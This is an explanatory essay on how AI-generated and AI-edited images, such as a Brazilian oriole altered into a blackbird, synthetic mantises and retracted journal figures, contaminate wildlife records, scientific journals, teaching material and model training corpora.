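# Synthetic scientific images in reference collections and training data

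## What synthetic scientific images are and how they travel

A synthetic image is a picture made wholly or mostly by a generative model rather than recorded by a camera or other instrument. If it appears to show a bird, a pressed plant, a slice of tissue or a laboratory result, people can mistake it for scientific evidence. Such pictures have appeared in wildlife databases, journals and teaching material, and developers train new models on images from these same sources. A generated picture of a robin is harmless on a greeting card, but in an archive of sightings it counts as evidence that someone saw the bird.

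### How a generator makes a picture

Many image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney, are diffusion models. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how they work. In training, software gradually shrinks the pixel values of real images and adds random noise, so that a picture x becomes √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise. As a falls from 1 to 0, the picture fades until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse this by estimating how each pixel in a noisy picture should change to make the whole look more like the training images. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the network's estimates. A written prompt steers the process because the network was trained on captioned images and takes the prompt as another input.

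Kamb and Ganguli point out that a network that learned this task perfectly could only return its training images. It produces new pictures because it learns the task imperfectly. In the networks they studied, each pixel changes according to a small neighbourhood around it, so one patch may come to resemble a piece of one training image while a distant patch comes to resemble a piece of another. The result is a mosaic whose parts agree with their neighbours but don't necessarily fit together as a whole, which explains why generated images can show the wrong number of legs. Their theory closely predicted individual images from small networks, with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The figure fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a picture, so the theory probably only partly explains how large commercial generators produce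 new images.

Each pixel in a photograph corresponds to photons from the real world, the science photographer Frankel writes in *Will AI jeopardize science photography?*, a 2025 essay in Nature. A generator works only from the general look of its training images, not from a particular animal, and it tends to favor common features over rare ones. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a "common knowledge bias" that suppresses unusual attributes. When asked for a smiling rose, one leading model drew a good rose but left out the face. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) gives an example from portraits. Starting from the same noise, a shallower network drew a blond man, a type that made up 0.86% of its training images, and a deeper one drew a man who was not blond, a type that made up 41%. This single pair of pictures does not show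 how often that happens. But odd individuals, juvenile plumages and local forms are a large part of what scientists want from an archive, and these are what a generator is most likely to leave out.

Generators also rework photographs. A small or blurred image is compatible with many sharp ones, and an upscaler produces only one of them. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, call it hallucination when the output loses or alters something in the true scene, or adds something that was not there. When 200 people rated 540 upscaled images for hallucination, standard measures of image quality correlated only weakly with their ratings, none above 0.30.

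Such a change can be large enough to make the image look like a different species. Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an Epaulet Oriole from Amazonian Brazil and asked it to "make this look better". The output, which the bird-sightings database eBird reproduces in its guidance to contributors, looks almost exactly like a Red-winged Blackbird, a common North American bird of a different genus. One example cannot prove the cause, but a tendency to make images resemble more familiar subjects would produce this result.

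### What a reference collection is for

A reference collection is a store of images that people consult as evidence of what something looks like or where someone found it. The Macaulay Library, the media archive behind eBird, is the largest such collection for living things. Scientists have used its photographs in hundreds of papers as evidence of plumage, moult, behaviour and distribution. Merlin, an app that identifies birds, is also trained on the archive.

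Because a photograph records a whole scene, researchers can use it to answer questions the photographer never had in mind. In *INQUIRE-Search*, Vendrow, Chae and colleagues (2025) searched about 300 million images on iNaturalist, a site where anyone can post sightings of wild organisms, for birds with food in their bills. They found 669 usable pictures of American Robins feeding, enough to compare summer and winter diets. They ran similar searches for young trees in burned forest and for milkweed in flower. A generated image of a robin with a worm would have been included in the same count, even though it doesn't record a real feeding.

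Biologists traditionally base an identification on a voucher specimen, a preserved organism that a museum keeps so that others can check it again, even decades later. *The Creatures Born From Code*, a 2026 feature by Ryan, retells the story of the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly that Linnaeus included in a work of 1763. The insect specialist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen and found that somebody had painted the spots on the wings of a common species. Someone who doubts a photograph has less to check: the pixels, the date and place, and whatever the photographer can add.

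In laboratories and hospitals, the image is often the measurement itself. The dark bands of a western blot show which proteins a sample contains and roughly how much of each. Pathologists identify disease from stained tissue, and radiologists from scans. Frankel describes a researcher who retouched a photograph of a droplet to make it rounder. The droplet's roundness showed how strongly the surface repelled water, so altering the picture altered the data. Image generators can produce a picture without any physical sample. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, generated realistic micrographs and tissue images that were "meaningless in science" but could have illustrated an experiment nobody had done.

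### Five kinds of image

The word "fake" covers pictures that a curator has to treat differently. At one extreme is the wholly synthetic image. Anderson (2026), in *Synthetic Species in Practice*, traced one on iNaturalist that showed a dead leaf mantis, supposedly from a Malaysian forest, but the insect never existed.

In a generative edit, a model adds invented detail to a real photograph. eBird shows a Grasshopper Sparrow before and after AI "enhancement". The tool deleted the food in the bird's bill, drew a new lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe beside the throat that this species does not have. Anyone using the edited image would miss evidence of the bird's diet and learn a false field mark. Lees told Ryan that such edits are probably much more common than attempts to pass off a fully generated picture as a sighting.

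Heavy conventional processing can mislead too. eBird's example is a photo of a Bald Eagle whose photographer pushed the shadow setting so far that the feathers appear to change colour. The software distorted what the camera had recorded but added no new content. In practice, conventional processing is hard to distinguish from generative editing. iNaturalist accepts AI-assisted noise reduction, while eBird warns that even the default settings of such tools are likely to introduce false detail. Phones make the distinction harder still. One contributor to the iNaturalist forum thread *AI Generated or Enhanced Images as "observations"* describes pointing a phone out of the window at night, seeing a black screen, and getting a detailed, rather painterly picture from the automatic processing.

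The remaining two kinds are declared as synthetic. A declared illustration carries a label. Frankel, for example, had DALL-E make a picture of a chemist's fluorescing nanocrystals and printed it, labelled, beside the real photographs. The picture was attractive but wrong, because each vial held dots of several colours, which would mean a mixture of materials. Declared synthetic data are images that researchers make for a technical purpose. *HalluGen* (2025), for instance, is a method for adding false detail to magnetic resonance images, and the dataset released with it marks the false patches so that others can test whether their software finds them.

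In a 2026 letter quoted in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026), Lees and colleagues warned of databases becoming "appreciably contaminated" by generated media. Contamination here means the presence of undeclared synthetic or generatively edited images among images that users take to be authentic. The mantis and sparrow images therefore contaminate a collection if they are unmarked, whatever their contributors intended. The eagle image does not, though a careful curator will still want to mark it. The nanocrystal images and doctored scans contaminate a collection of authentic images only if they enter it without their labels.

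Synthetic images can easily lose the signs that they are synthetic. In 2026 a developer openly released AI-drawn stickers of about 11,000 bird species, nearly all those alive, according to the Chinese news report *10亿Token开源万只假鸟，AI伪科普正在“污染”下一代的常识* (凤凰网, 2026). The developer's scripts had gathered photographs from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons and given them to an image generator in grids of nine. In testing, the generator painted red irises black, fused toes together and put a sparrow's long legs on hummingbirds. A sticker's white border makes it plain that the image is a drawing, but viewers lose that warning once somebody crops out the border and saves the file under the species' name.

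Automated collection does much the same unintentionally. *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019* (2025) describes training images that the organisers of a plant-recognition contest took largely from the web. Search engines returned drawings, scanned herbarium sheets, logos and maps along with the photographs. Drawings were most likely to be included for rare species, because the web often had nothing else. The bird stickers have the same weakness, because the developer had to piece together references for obscure species from partial photographs. The drawings based on the least evidence are therefore of birds for which a collector would find few other images.

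### From upload to training corpus

Suppose a walker photographs a small brown bird, sharpens the image with an AI tool, and posts the result on iNaturalist. The file may carry a provenance record, which describes who or what made the image, when, and how it was changed. Most cameras record some of this, such as the time and exposure, as EXIF data. A newer standard, C2PA (also called Content Credentials), adds cryptographically signed entries, and the major AI generators attach these to their output. Users in the forum threads *Is EXIF data automatically stripped from uploaded photos* and *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* report that iNaturalist removes both kinds of data from the stored file. It copies the EXIF data to the photo's web page, but not the C2PA record, so people identifying the bird there won't see a signed statement that AI made or altered the picture.

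Next, other users identify the species in the picture. An observation with a photo, a date and coordinates can become "Research Grade" when more than two-thirds of identifiers agree on the species, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, and two people are enough. Users can vote separately on whether the picture is true to the scene, but somebody has to think of doing so. A user who suspects that an image is wholly generated can also flag it. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains that the site then hides the picture and demotes the record to "casual". This check depends on suspicion, and a generated bird that looks typical of its species gives people little reason to be suspicious and makes it easier for them to agree on the name.

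Research Grade records with suitable licences go on to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools species records from around the world. iNaturalist (2024) warns in its GBIF dataset description that the archive's maintainers have not reviewed most of what observers and identifiers entered. GBIF runs more than 50 automated checks on incoming data, covering species names, coordinates, dates and logical consistency. The sharpened bird passes them all because its date and place are genuine. Other portals then copy the data. One in Croatia holds a version of iNaturalist's dataset that includes only records created by 11 May 2026. If somebody exposes a picture after a copy was made, the correction has to pass through the same chain of sites, and it will never reach an old download on a researcher's computer.

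By the time a scientist uses the record in a paper, it may be a table row listing the species, coordinates and date. Vendrow and colleagues note that most ecological work with these databases uses only that information, so the scientist has no need to open the photograph. In their own study, a reviewer did look at each picture, but to see whether food was visible in the bird's bill.

The last place these images reach is a training corpus, the set of images from which a model learns. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 214 million images covering 952,257 taxa, including 151 million citizen-science pictures that came through GBIF. They reconciled species names, removed museum labels, empty camera-trap frames and human faces, and deleted exact duplicates. These steps would not catch a convincing synthetic picture of a bird.

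### What two users stand to lose

The damage a false record does to a species map depends on where it falls. One more robin in a city full of robins doesn't change the map, but a false record at the edge of a range can, because range limits rest on the outermost records. Researchers use those limits to track how species move as the climate warms. The altered oriole image would have added a Red-winged Blackbird in Brazil and removed an oriole that was really there. Ryan reports that iNaturalist briefly held a Brazilian blackbird record created this way before somebody caught it.

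Contributors to the forum find such catches somewhat reassuring, because a startling record attracts experts, who compare the season, the habitat and the observer's other sightings. This reasoning is fair for birds, which have many knowledgeable watchers. It is weaker for mantises, where only a handful of specialists may be able to catch a fake before it reaches the map. Expert attention to startling records also does little about plausible fakes inside the known range, which can still distort a study of diet or flowering time.

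A developer training a classifier has a similar problem, because some species have far fewer pictures than others. Users had flagged only about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. Users flag only what they notice, so the true figure could be much higher, but even then a model might still identify common species well. In the plant contest's training set, however, many species had only a few pictures, or even one. If one of three pictures of an orchid is false, a third of what the model learns about that orchid is false. Testing may not reveal the error, because developers often draw their test images from the same platforms, and a model that has learned an invented throat stripe will score well on test pictures that share it.

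## How false images have entered wildlife records

### An oriole becomes a blackbird

The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes how a photographer in central Brazil took a picture of an Epaulet Oriole, a common bird there, and asked an AI tool to improve it. The result looked like a Red-winged Blackbird, and the photographer posted it on iNaturalist. Nobody had recorded that North American species in that part of the country, so the picture seemed to document an important first. According to Ryan, somebody then noticed the problem and iNaturalist hid the image, but Ryan doesn't name the person or explain how they recognized it.

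Reports differ on what the photographer typed. The Irish Examiner says the request was to make the picture "look better", while Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* gives it as "improve this photo". The first version may be a mix-up with an experiment in which Lees and colleagues used almost the same words on a different oriole photograph. In both versions, the photographer wanted a better picture of the same bird. Both species are black with a bright shoulder patch, so a tool that replaces the oriole's yellow with some red has made most of the changes needed to turn one into the other. The altered picture matched the name on the record, so only the location could make an identifier suspicious.

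Lees and colleagues described the danger in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, a July 2026 commentary in Nature Ecology & Evolution. The group includes iNaturalist staff and scientists at Cornell University, whose Lab of Ornithology runs eBird and the Macaulay Library. Besides altering the oriole picture, they had Gemini 3 generate a picture of a blackbird from a written prompt alone. The prompt, which eBird reproduces, asked for a male on a thin, lichen-covered branch against a bright blue sky, seen from below as if through a 500 mm lens at 100 metres. The picture had no obvious flaw, although the bird may have had fewer than the correct 12 tail feathers. The group predicted that the altered oriole would fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. One picture from each prompt can't show how often a tool changes the species, but the Brazilian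 record shows that this has happened outside a demonstration.

Sometimes a photo is altered without the photographer asking. In the iNaturalist forum thread *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a contributor who mostly identifies anoles, a group of small lizards, describes blurry or distant pictures from the United States. The animals look roughly like anoles but often have stripes along the body that the local species lack. All the pictures came from recent Samsung Galaxy phones. The contributor suspects that the phones' automatic processing adds the stripes, but had no such phone to test this on. Another contributor says that Google's Pixel 10 also adds detail by default, including nonsense text.

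These are anecdotes, and poor focus could explain some of the odd lizards. If the suspicion is right, the people posting the pictures don't know anything is wrong. The anole specialist identifies the animal in such a record only as far as the picture allows, often to the genus or just to "lizards". This keeps the record as evidence that a lizard was there, but it requires someone who knows the local anoles well enough to suspect that the stripes are wrong.

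The oriole's photographer chose to upload the file but, by all accounts, believed that it showed the bird in front of the camera. The case is a counterexample to one sceptic's claim, in the thread *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test*, that AI images can get into iNaturalist only if users "deliberately upload" them, if that means knowing the images are false. Tony Iwane, iNaturalist's director of community support and one of Lees's co-authors, likewise told the Irish Examiner that most cases were unlikely to be malicious.

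### Pictures of animals nobody photographed

Some people generate a whole picture and mean no harm. In one example from eBird, a contributor submitted a real photograph of a Puerto Rican Woodpecker along with a generated picture meant to show the same bird more clearly. The generated picture changed the bird's plumage, posture and surrounding habitat. In another example, the contributor had no photograph and uploaded a generated picture of what they believed they had seen. Such a sighting may well be real, but the picture adds no evidence for it, because a generator can illustrate a mistaken memory as easily as a correct one.

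People posted borrowed photographs long before image generators existed, for the same reason that some now post synthetic ones. A contributor to *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, who explains how the site handles suspensions, says that many of them had failed to get a picture and thought they ought to supply one. The contributor adds that iNaturalist's design encourages this a little, because its upload form and quality grades favour records with evidence attached. Some users may also copy a picture from the web without realising that it is synthetic.

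Some people submit false images to avoid the work of finding an animal. In the forum thread *Beware*, the organiser of a class project guesses that a student made a picture of a ladybug, with AI or perhaps Photoshop, to get credit without looking for a real insect. The organiser had no proof. Students had already submitted photographs from the internet as their own, and gave themselves away by choosing species far out of range or birds in the wrong plumage for the season.

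The willow tit reported in northeast Scotland in November 2025 was a more serious case. The report excited birdwatchers on social media because the species is extremely rare there. A picture on a Scottish birding site showed the bird with its beak in a feeder. Ryan reports that Lees recognised the picture as a fake from the deformed feet and beak, but thought it almost good enough to fool some ornithologists. Ryan does not report who made the image or what the site did with the record.

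Feet and beaks are useful places to look for signs of a synthetic image because birdwatchers know what they should look like. Such signs are harder to recognize in an animal that few people have studied. Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, has documented two synthetic mantises there. The first prompted *Synthetic Species* (March 2026), which called for a ban on AI-generated images in the formal naming of animals. In a July 2026 article on the second mantis, Anderson recalls that the first had obvious anatomical impossibilities.

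The second mantis was the supposed dead leaf mantis from Malaysia. It hung upright from a branch by its hind legs, with a diamond-shaped false leaf over its body, and had all the general features of its genus, *Deroplatys*. Anderson became suspicious because the head shape, antennae and body patterns were unlike any seen before. The picture is no longer on iNaturalist, according to Ryan.

Unfamiliar features are hard to rely on as a sign that an image is fake, because a new species would have them too. Someone who knew the group less well could have taken the head and antennae as evidence of a discovery. This worries both Lees, who told Ryan that "it would be easy to claim a discovery" with such an image, and Anderson, who expects a case to appear eventually in the scientific literature.

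Anderson takes the difference between the two mantises as a sign that image generators are improving rapidly. Two pictures from unidentified makers are weak evidence for a trend, since the second person may have had a better tool or taken more care. A small experiment in the forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* gives the claim more support. A user gave Gemini two of their own photographs, a sharp close-up of a moth and a slightly blurred picture of a jumping spider that mimics ants. The whole prompt was "Generate a new image based on this one." Gemini produced a new image of each animal and reproduced the spider photograph's poor focus and grain. Another user, who had been suspicious of pictures that looked too good, conceded that this test no longer worked.

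### What the flag counts measure

By the summer of 2026, iNaturalist users had marked about 1,400 images for AI use, roughly 600 of them as fully generated, according to The Next Web. In an archive of 610 million images, that is a little over two marked images per million, including about one per million marked as fully generated. Ryan puts the archive at about 500 million images, which would make little difference to these rates.

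The 610 million total is a count of images, not observations. One observation can hold several images, so any percentage depends on which unit is used. The 1,400 figure is also hard to interpret, because on iNaturalist a flag applies to a single image, while a vote against an altered image applies to the whole observation. The Next Web's description suggests that the figure combines flags and votes, in which case it may be a sum of images and observations.

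The split between the two groups is also uncertain, because two careful users could put the same image in different groups. Gemini can check a picture for the hidden mark that Google's AI tools leave, but a contributor to *AI edited vs AI generated images* points out that the mark doesn't show whether the tool made the picture or only edited it.

Neither figure measures prevalence, the share of iNaturalist's images that are synthetic or altered. An image is counted only if somebody looks at it, becomes suspicious, knows about the marking tools and uses them. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, contributors note that the flag was still very new and that people were mostly catching poorly made fakes. Many identifiers also confirm familiar species from a quick view, without opening the full record. Nobody knows what share of false images users catch, but if it were one in a hundred, 1,400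 marks would correspond to 140,000 false images, or about 0.02% of the archive.

Many of the archive's images predate convincing image generators, so the rate of synthetic images must be higher among recent uploads than in the whole collection.

For these reasons, the count is best read as an approximate lower bound. Some of the flags are probably wrong. One user opened a flagged picture at random and found an isopod, a relative of the woodlouse, whose odd segments could have been a natural deformity. Most of the other flagged pictures this user saw did look synthetic. A few mistaken flags matter much less than the false images nobody noticed, but they mean that 1,400 isn't a count of confirmed cases.

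Lees and colleagues had found several hundred suspect images across the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and WikiAves, a Brazilian site for bird photographs, according to The Next Web. That is fewer than iNaturalist's users alone had marked, presumably because the count was made at a different date or used a stricter standard. The commentary doesn't offer an overall estimate, and Hawking quotes the scientists as saying that "it is unclear at present how pervasive this problem may be".

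### The case for a small problem

Many experienced iNaturalist users think the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, several criticise Anderson's first article. One calls it an opinion piece presented as research, because Anderson saw a generated observation and wrote about it without doing a study. The journal, Soothsayer, exists, although the same user doubted it. The second mantis article appeared in its seventh volume, but other users found that Anderson writes most of the journal's articles and seems to publish it.

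The criticism is fair if someone cites the article as evidence of a widespread problem, because a case report can't show how many such images exist. It is weaker against the cases themselves. A specialist's report can establish that one false mantis image reached a database, regardless of who publishes the report, and the second picture is no longer on iNaturalist.

The sceptics also argue that, besides looking real, a fake has to show the right organism for the season in a habitat that suits the coordinates, and fit with whatever else the observer posted that day. One identifier gives the example of a morel mushroom in October. Only two species fruit then, so a picture of any other would lead this person to investigate further and look through the account's other records. Several matching pictures from different angles are even harder to fake, at least for now.

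Ordinary records rarely get so much attention. Another contributor to the same thread has seen several people confirm the species in plainly stolen photographs before anyone questioned where the pictures came from. An experiment on eBird suggests that a false record can pass easily if it is unremarkable. *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, by Streby and three anonymous colleagues, describes submitting invented sightings without photographs in 2017. eBird accepted all 19,295 that matched its expectations for the place and date. iNaturalist relies much more on pictures, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it shows that plausibility is weak as the main test because a forger can look up what is plausible.

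A false record on iNaturalist earns no money and little fame, and someone with bad intentions can do more damage elsewhere with scams or fake reviews. The site has so many leaderboards that topping one brings little recognition. This suggests that most fakes will come from scattered, unskilled users rather than from organised campaigns, which is consistent with the suspected ladybug case.

But false records do sometimes bring rewards. Teachers set quotas, and some public events recognize whoever records the most species. The largest of these events, the City Nature Challenge, has already had trouble with stolen pictures. The argument about rewards also applies only to people who set out to deceive, so it doesn't apply to the oriole or the striped lizards.

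Stolen photographs are still a more visible problem than AI-generated images. *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* reports 12 pages of AI flags and 422 pages of copyright flags over the same period, a ratio of about 1 to 35. The true gap may be smaller, because a reverse image search can often find the source of a stolen photograph, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find.

Ordinary mistakes are more common than false images. iNaturalist once estimated that 95% of its Research Grade observations were correct, which leaves about 50,000 wrong ones per million. That is an average, and some of the figures behind it rest on very few records. The 6.25% error rate for Asia, for example, came from three wrong observations. Even so, unmarked false images would have to outnumber marked ones by about 20,000 to 1 to match this level of error. Misidentification is probably the greater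 concern for anyone studying a common species over a wide area.

If someone gives a real photograph the wrong name, however, a later expert can look at it again and correct the name. An expert who re-examines the Brazilian image will see a blackbird, and would need the original file to identify the bird as an oriole.

### A disputed rise in Brazil

The most ambitious attempt to find a larger effect is Xinming Du's *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science*, which users discuss in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. Du found that eBird records of rare species in parts of Brazil where they are ecologically unlikely to occur rose by about 22% after the start of the AI period, which Du dates to 2021. The share of these records that eBird flagged for expert review fell by 9.7 percentage points.

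One example is the Harpy Eagle, a raptor that depends on continuous rainforest. From 2017 to 2020, eBird had no records of it in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover. Several records then appeared in parts of Maranhão and Piauí with less than 2% forest cover. Across all rare species, new pairings of a species with a sparsely forested municipality rose about 20%, from 262 to 315 a year.

A rise in strange records does not show a rise in synthetic pictures, because most eBird sightings come without a photograph. One user objects that Du should have checked how many of the doubtful records had one and how many of those pictures looked generated. The period Du examined also starts in 2021, a year before the public got DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, so it includes a year when few birdwatchers could have made a convincing fake.

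The Brazilian figures are weak evidence of contamination by generated images because they have other possible explanations. eBird may have gained many casual users in Brazil after the pandemic, and novices make more mistakes. Some may have trusted an app that misidentified the bird, which would be an effect of AI but not of image generation. A user who reviews Brazilian records for eBird suggests another explanation. Visiting birdwatchers often start a list at their hotel and leave it running all day while they drive between forests. eBird then places every bird at the hotel, which could put a real Harpy Eagle in a town without any fraud.

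### Older frauds and what has changed

False wildlife records existed long before computers. The Charlton brimstone, the painted butterfly that Fabricius exposed, was a gift to the London chemist James Petiver from his friend William Charlton. Petiver described it in the early 1700s, and it later deceived Linnaeus. Nobody knows whether Charlton meant it as a fraud or a joke. Ryan writes that a curator at the British Museum is said to have been so angry that he stamped on the specimen and destroyed it.

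In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, a user describes two later British cases. In the Hastings Rarities, somebody passed off bird specimens as having been collected in Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many would have been the first of their species recorded in the country. On the Scottish island of Rum in the 1940s, a botanist planted rare plants to support his own theories. Both frauds took decades to prove. The user thinks generative AI gives people a new way to create fakes, as they have long done, and that fakes are now easier to identify.

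The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how much work the older frauds took. The brimstone's maker had to paint a butterfly's wings carefully, whoever was behind the Hastings birds had to obtain the actual birds, and the botanist had to get living plants onto an island. That effort limited how many false records one person could produce. The frauds also left objects behind, and Fabricius could inspect the painted wings because the museum still had them.

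Generating a picture takes a one-sentence prompt and a few seconds. According to 凤凰网, the developer of the bird stickers could not write code but covered some 11,000 species in less than a week by running eight AI sessions at once. The pictures are illustrations, and the project used up several weekly allowances on a $200 subscription, but it shows how little time now limits the number of pictures one person can make. For someone submitting such images as sightings, choosing believable places and dates would probably take longer than generating the images.

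The other change is that an honest person can now submit a false record without knowing it. Someone had to decide to paint the butterfly and to plant the flowers on Rum, so investigators could look for a motive or a pattern in that person's earlier reports. Identifiers on iNaturalist still do this by checking an account's history. This can help expose a student who invents a ladybug, but if a careful birdwatcher's new phone or editing tool redraws a wing, their years of honest records make the false picture easier to believe.

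## How false images have entered journals and teaching material

Unlike iNaturalist, a scientific journal has editors and outside reviewers look at a paper before publishing it. When a false picture gets past them and the journal retracts the paper, it publishes a dated notice. Readers can often use this to work out how long the picture went uncorrected and who noticed it.

### Anatomy that could not exist

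The best-known case is from February 2024. *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) reviewed research on the stem cells that give rise to sperm. One figure was supposed to show how researchers isolate these cells from a rat's testes and grow them. It showed an upright white rat with a penis taller than its body, beside labels such as "Testtomcels" and "Dissilced". Three more figures, supposedly of chemical signalling pathways, looked less absurd at first but contained similar nonsense text.

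The paper disclosed that its figures were made with Midjourney. The publisher, Frontiers, allowed this as long as authors declared it and checked the result for accuracy. The rat figure was an illustration that contained no data, and nobody would have measured anything from it, but its anatomy was wrong despite the disclosure.

Peer review partly worked. In *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), the publisher admits that one reviewer objected to the figures and asked for changes. The authors never responded, and the journal published the paper anyway. According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, a reviewer in the United States reportedly claimed to have judged only the scientific merit and left the decision about the figure to Frontiers. Readers spread the rat image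 across social media, and the journal retracted the paper on 16 February, three days after publishing it. Its notice, *Retraction* (2024), cites concerns about "the nature of its AI-generated figures". The retracted paper has since had about 500,000 page views and 31 citations, though some of the citations presumably discuss the scandal rather than the research.

The second case took longer to come to light and involved more than a faulty image. *Assessment of the efficacy of alkaline water in conjunction with conventional medication* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Medicine*, reported a randomised trial in which alkaline water reduced pain in patients with chronic gout. An anatomical figure in the paper showed the wrong number of bones in the lower leg and the arm, and one label read "Aliainine jerve sreiter".

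*离谱生成图像引发学术风暴* (裴, 2024) describes how the paper came to be retracted. Morgan Pfiffner, a researcher at the nutrition database Examine.com, was the first to notice the figure and posted it online. Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in manipulated research images, and another researcher, Thomas Kesteman, then raised concerns on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Kesteman could not find some of the paper's references in the usual databases. He also thought that some of the statistics were nearly impossible and that the pain scores followed a pattern no real patients would produce. The journal retracted the paper over the integrity of its data and the inaccurate figure.

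裴 dates the paper to 12 July 2024, but its bibliographic record gives 5 April, so the journal probably retracted it in July. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024), a digest from a news site that tracks retractions, lists the story in the week ending 27 July. The paper therefore went unretracted for about 14 to 16 weeks. In late August, a medical news site was still recommending alkaline water based on the paper.

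The gout figure was also only an illustration, and the number of bones it showed did not affect the trial's result. But the figure made people suspicious enough to read the tables. If the drawing had been competent, or had been left out, the trial's doubtful pain scores might still be in the literature.

Another nonsense figure, generated by AI, appeared in a paper on autism. *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, a newsletter article by a journalist who often covers retractions, reports that two independent reviewers apparently missed it over two rounds of review. Once readers knew about the figure, the journal's response was among the fastest the journalist had seen.

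### Edits to real recordings

A 2026 case in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) is more troubling because the picture was the evidence. *Bronchial Casts from Inhalation of Forest-Fire Smoke* (Wang and Mu, 2026) described an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. The photograph showed black, branching casts that had formed inside his airways, with a tape measure along the top for scale. NEJM published it on 18 April in a section for striking clinical pictures, and news outlets covered it.

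A commenter on PubPeer soon noticed the tape. Its scale started at 30 or 40, which is odd for a scientific photograph, and the digits in between ran roughly 1, 3, 4 and 9, with unreadable marks among them. The two doctors admitted that they had used an AI tool to move the tape to the top of the picture, and NEJM retracted the item on 29 April, after 11 days. The doctors wrote in the retraction notice that they had not known the journal's policies on image manipulation. NEJM allows AI tools if authors disclose them, according to an editor's note in Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man's Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026).

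Xiangdong Mu, one of the two doctors, defended the edit in Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026). He said the patient was critically ill and somebody had put the ruler down crookedly in a hurry. According to Mu, the doctors wanted a neater picture and changed no clinical information. They sent NEJM their original images, and neither they nor the journal has suggested that the diagnosis was wrong.

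Readers of that article disagreed about the penalty. One thought a correction with the unedited photograph would have been fairer. Another asked how anyone could trust the rest of the picture once AI had changed the scale. The doctors' account of their motive is believable, and this is the same kind of generative edit as the improved oriole. But the tape showed how big the casts were. Mu maintains that its scale is still accurate. If software garbled the numbers, though, it redrew at least part of the tape, and readers would need the originals to tell whether it also changed the spacing.

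A similar case involving a microscope video followed a few months later. In mid-September 2026, Nikon announced that Ning Xu, an optical engineer at the National University of Singapore, had won its Small World in Motion contest. The video showed cilia, the tiny hairs that sweep mucus out of the airways, in lung tissue from a child with a disease that affects them. Beneath the cilia were red, blue and purple structures that nobody could identify. *Contest-Winning Microscope Video Is Full of AI Confabulations, Scientists Say* (McKay, 2026) reports that users pointed out the discrepancies after Nikon reposted the video on LinkedIn. Xu said that the footage was real and that AI had only post-processed it. On 12 October, about four weeks after the announcement, IFLScience's *Award-Winning Microscope Video Disqualified From Prestigious Competition For Using Generative AI* (2026) reported that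 the video had been disqualified.

The contest celebrates the beauty of microscopy, so the video was partly meant to be admired. It was also supposed to be a recording of a sick child's cells, and a student who saw it might well have tried to identify the coloured structures.

### A joke X-ray

False medical images have also reached journals without AI. In 2015 somebody published an April Fools' article about "Tin Man syndrome", a made-up condition in which the heart sits in the abdomen, and illustrated it with an altered X-ray. Ten years later Medicine, the journal that had published the gout trial, printed a case report of a supposedly real patient with the condition. Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about it on 15 August, and a week later the journal retracted the report and five others that shared authors with it. One author admitted that the case was fake.

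A reader then found the same X-ray in a second paper. Retraction Watch's *Second study using 'Tin Man Syndrome' X-ray under scrutiny* (2025) identifies it in a figure in a 2021 Scientific Programming article, where it had been for about four years. Its creator had intended it as an obvious joke, but once somebody copied it without that context, the misplaced heart made it look like a rare case.

### Microbes, plants and textbooks

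Teaching material has no retraction notices, and the evidence about it is much weaker. The most forceful warning is biologist Brian J. Ford's *Mythical Microbes and the Contamination of Truth* (2026), a column in the McCrone Institute's journal The Microscope, which describes "a plague of fake images flooding the internet". Ford blames unscrupulous scholars and ill-informed graphic designers for images of microbes and microscope specimens that don't exist, and he fears that beginners will get a false idea of life from them. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Laboratory News, September 2026) similarly warns about online teaching and reference resources.

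Ford argues convincingly that microbes are vulnerable because most people, including students, have never looked closely at one and would not notice a wrong feature the way Lees noticed the willow tit's feet. He adds that natural history programmes don't help, because they rarely show microbes except as crude computer graphics. That complaint is older than image generators, so human illustrators probably made some of the bad pictures he objects to. The column is good evidence that an experienced observer sees a serious problem, but it describes a "plague" without giving a rate, so a curator or teacher can't learn from it whether one microbe picture in ten is invented or one in a thousand.

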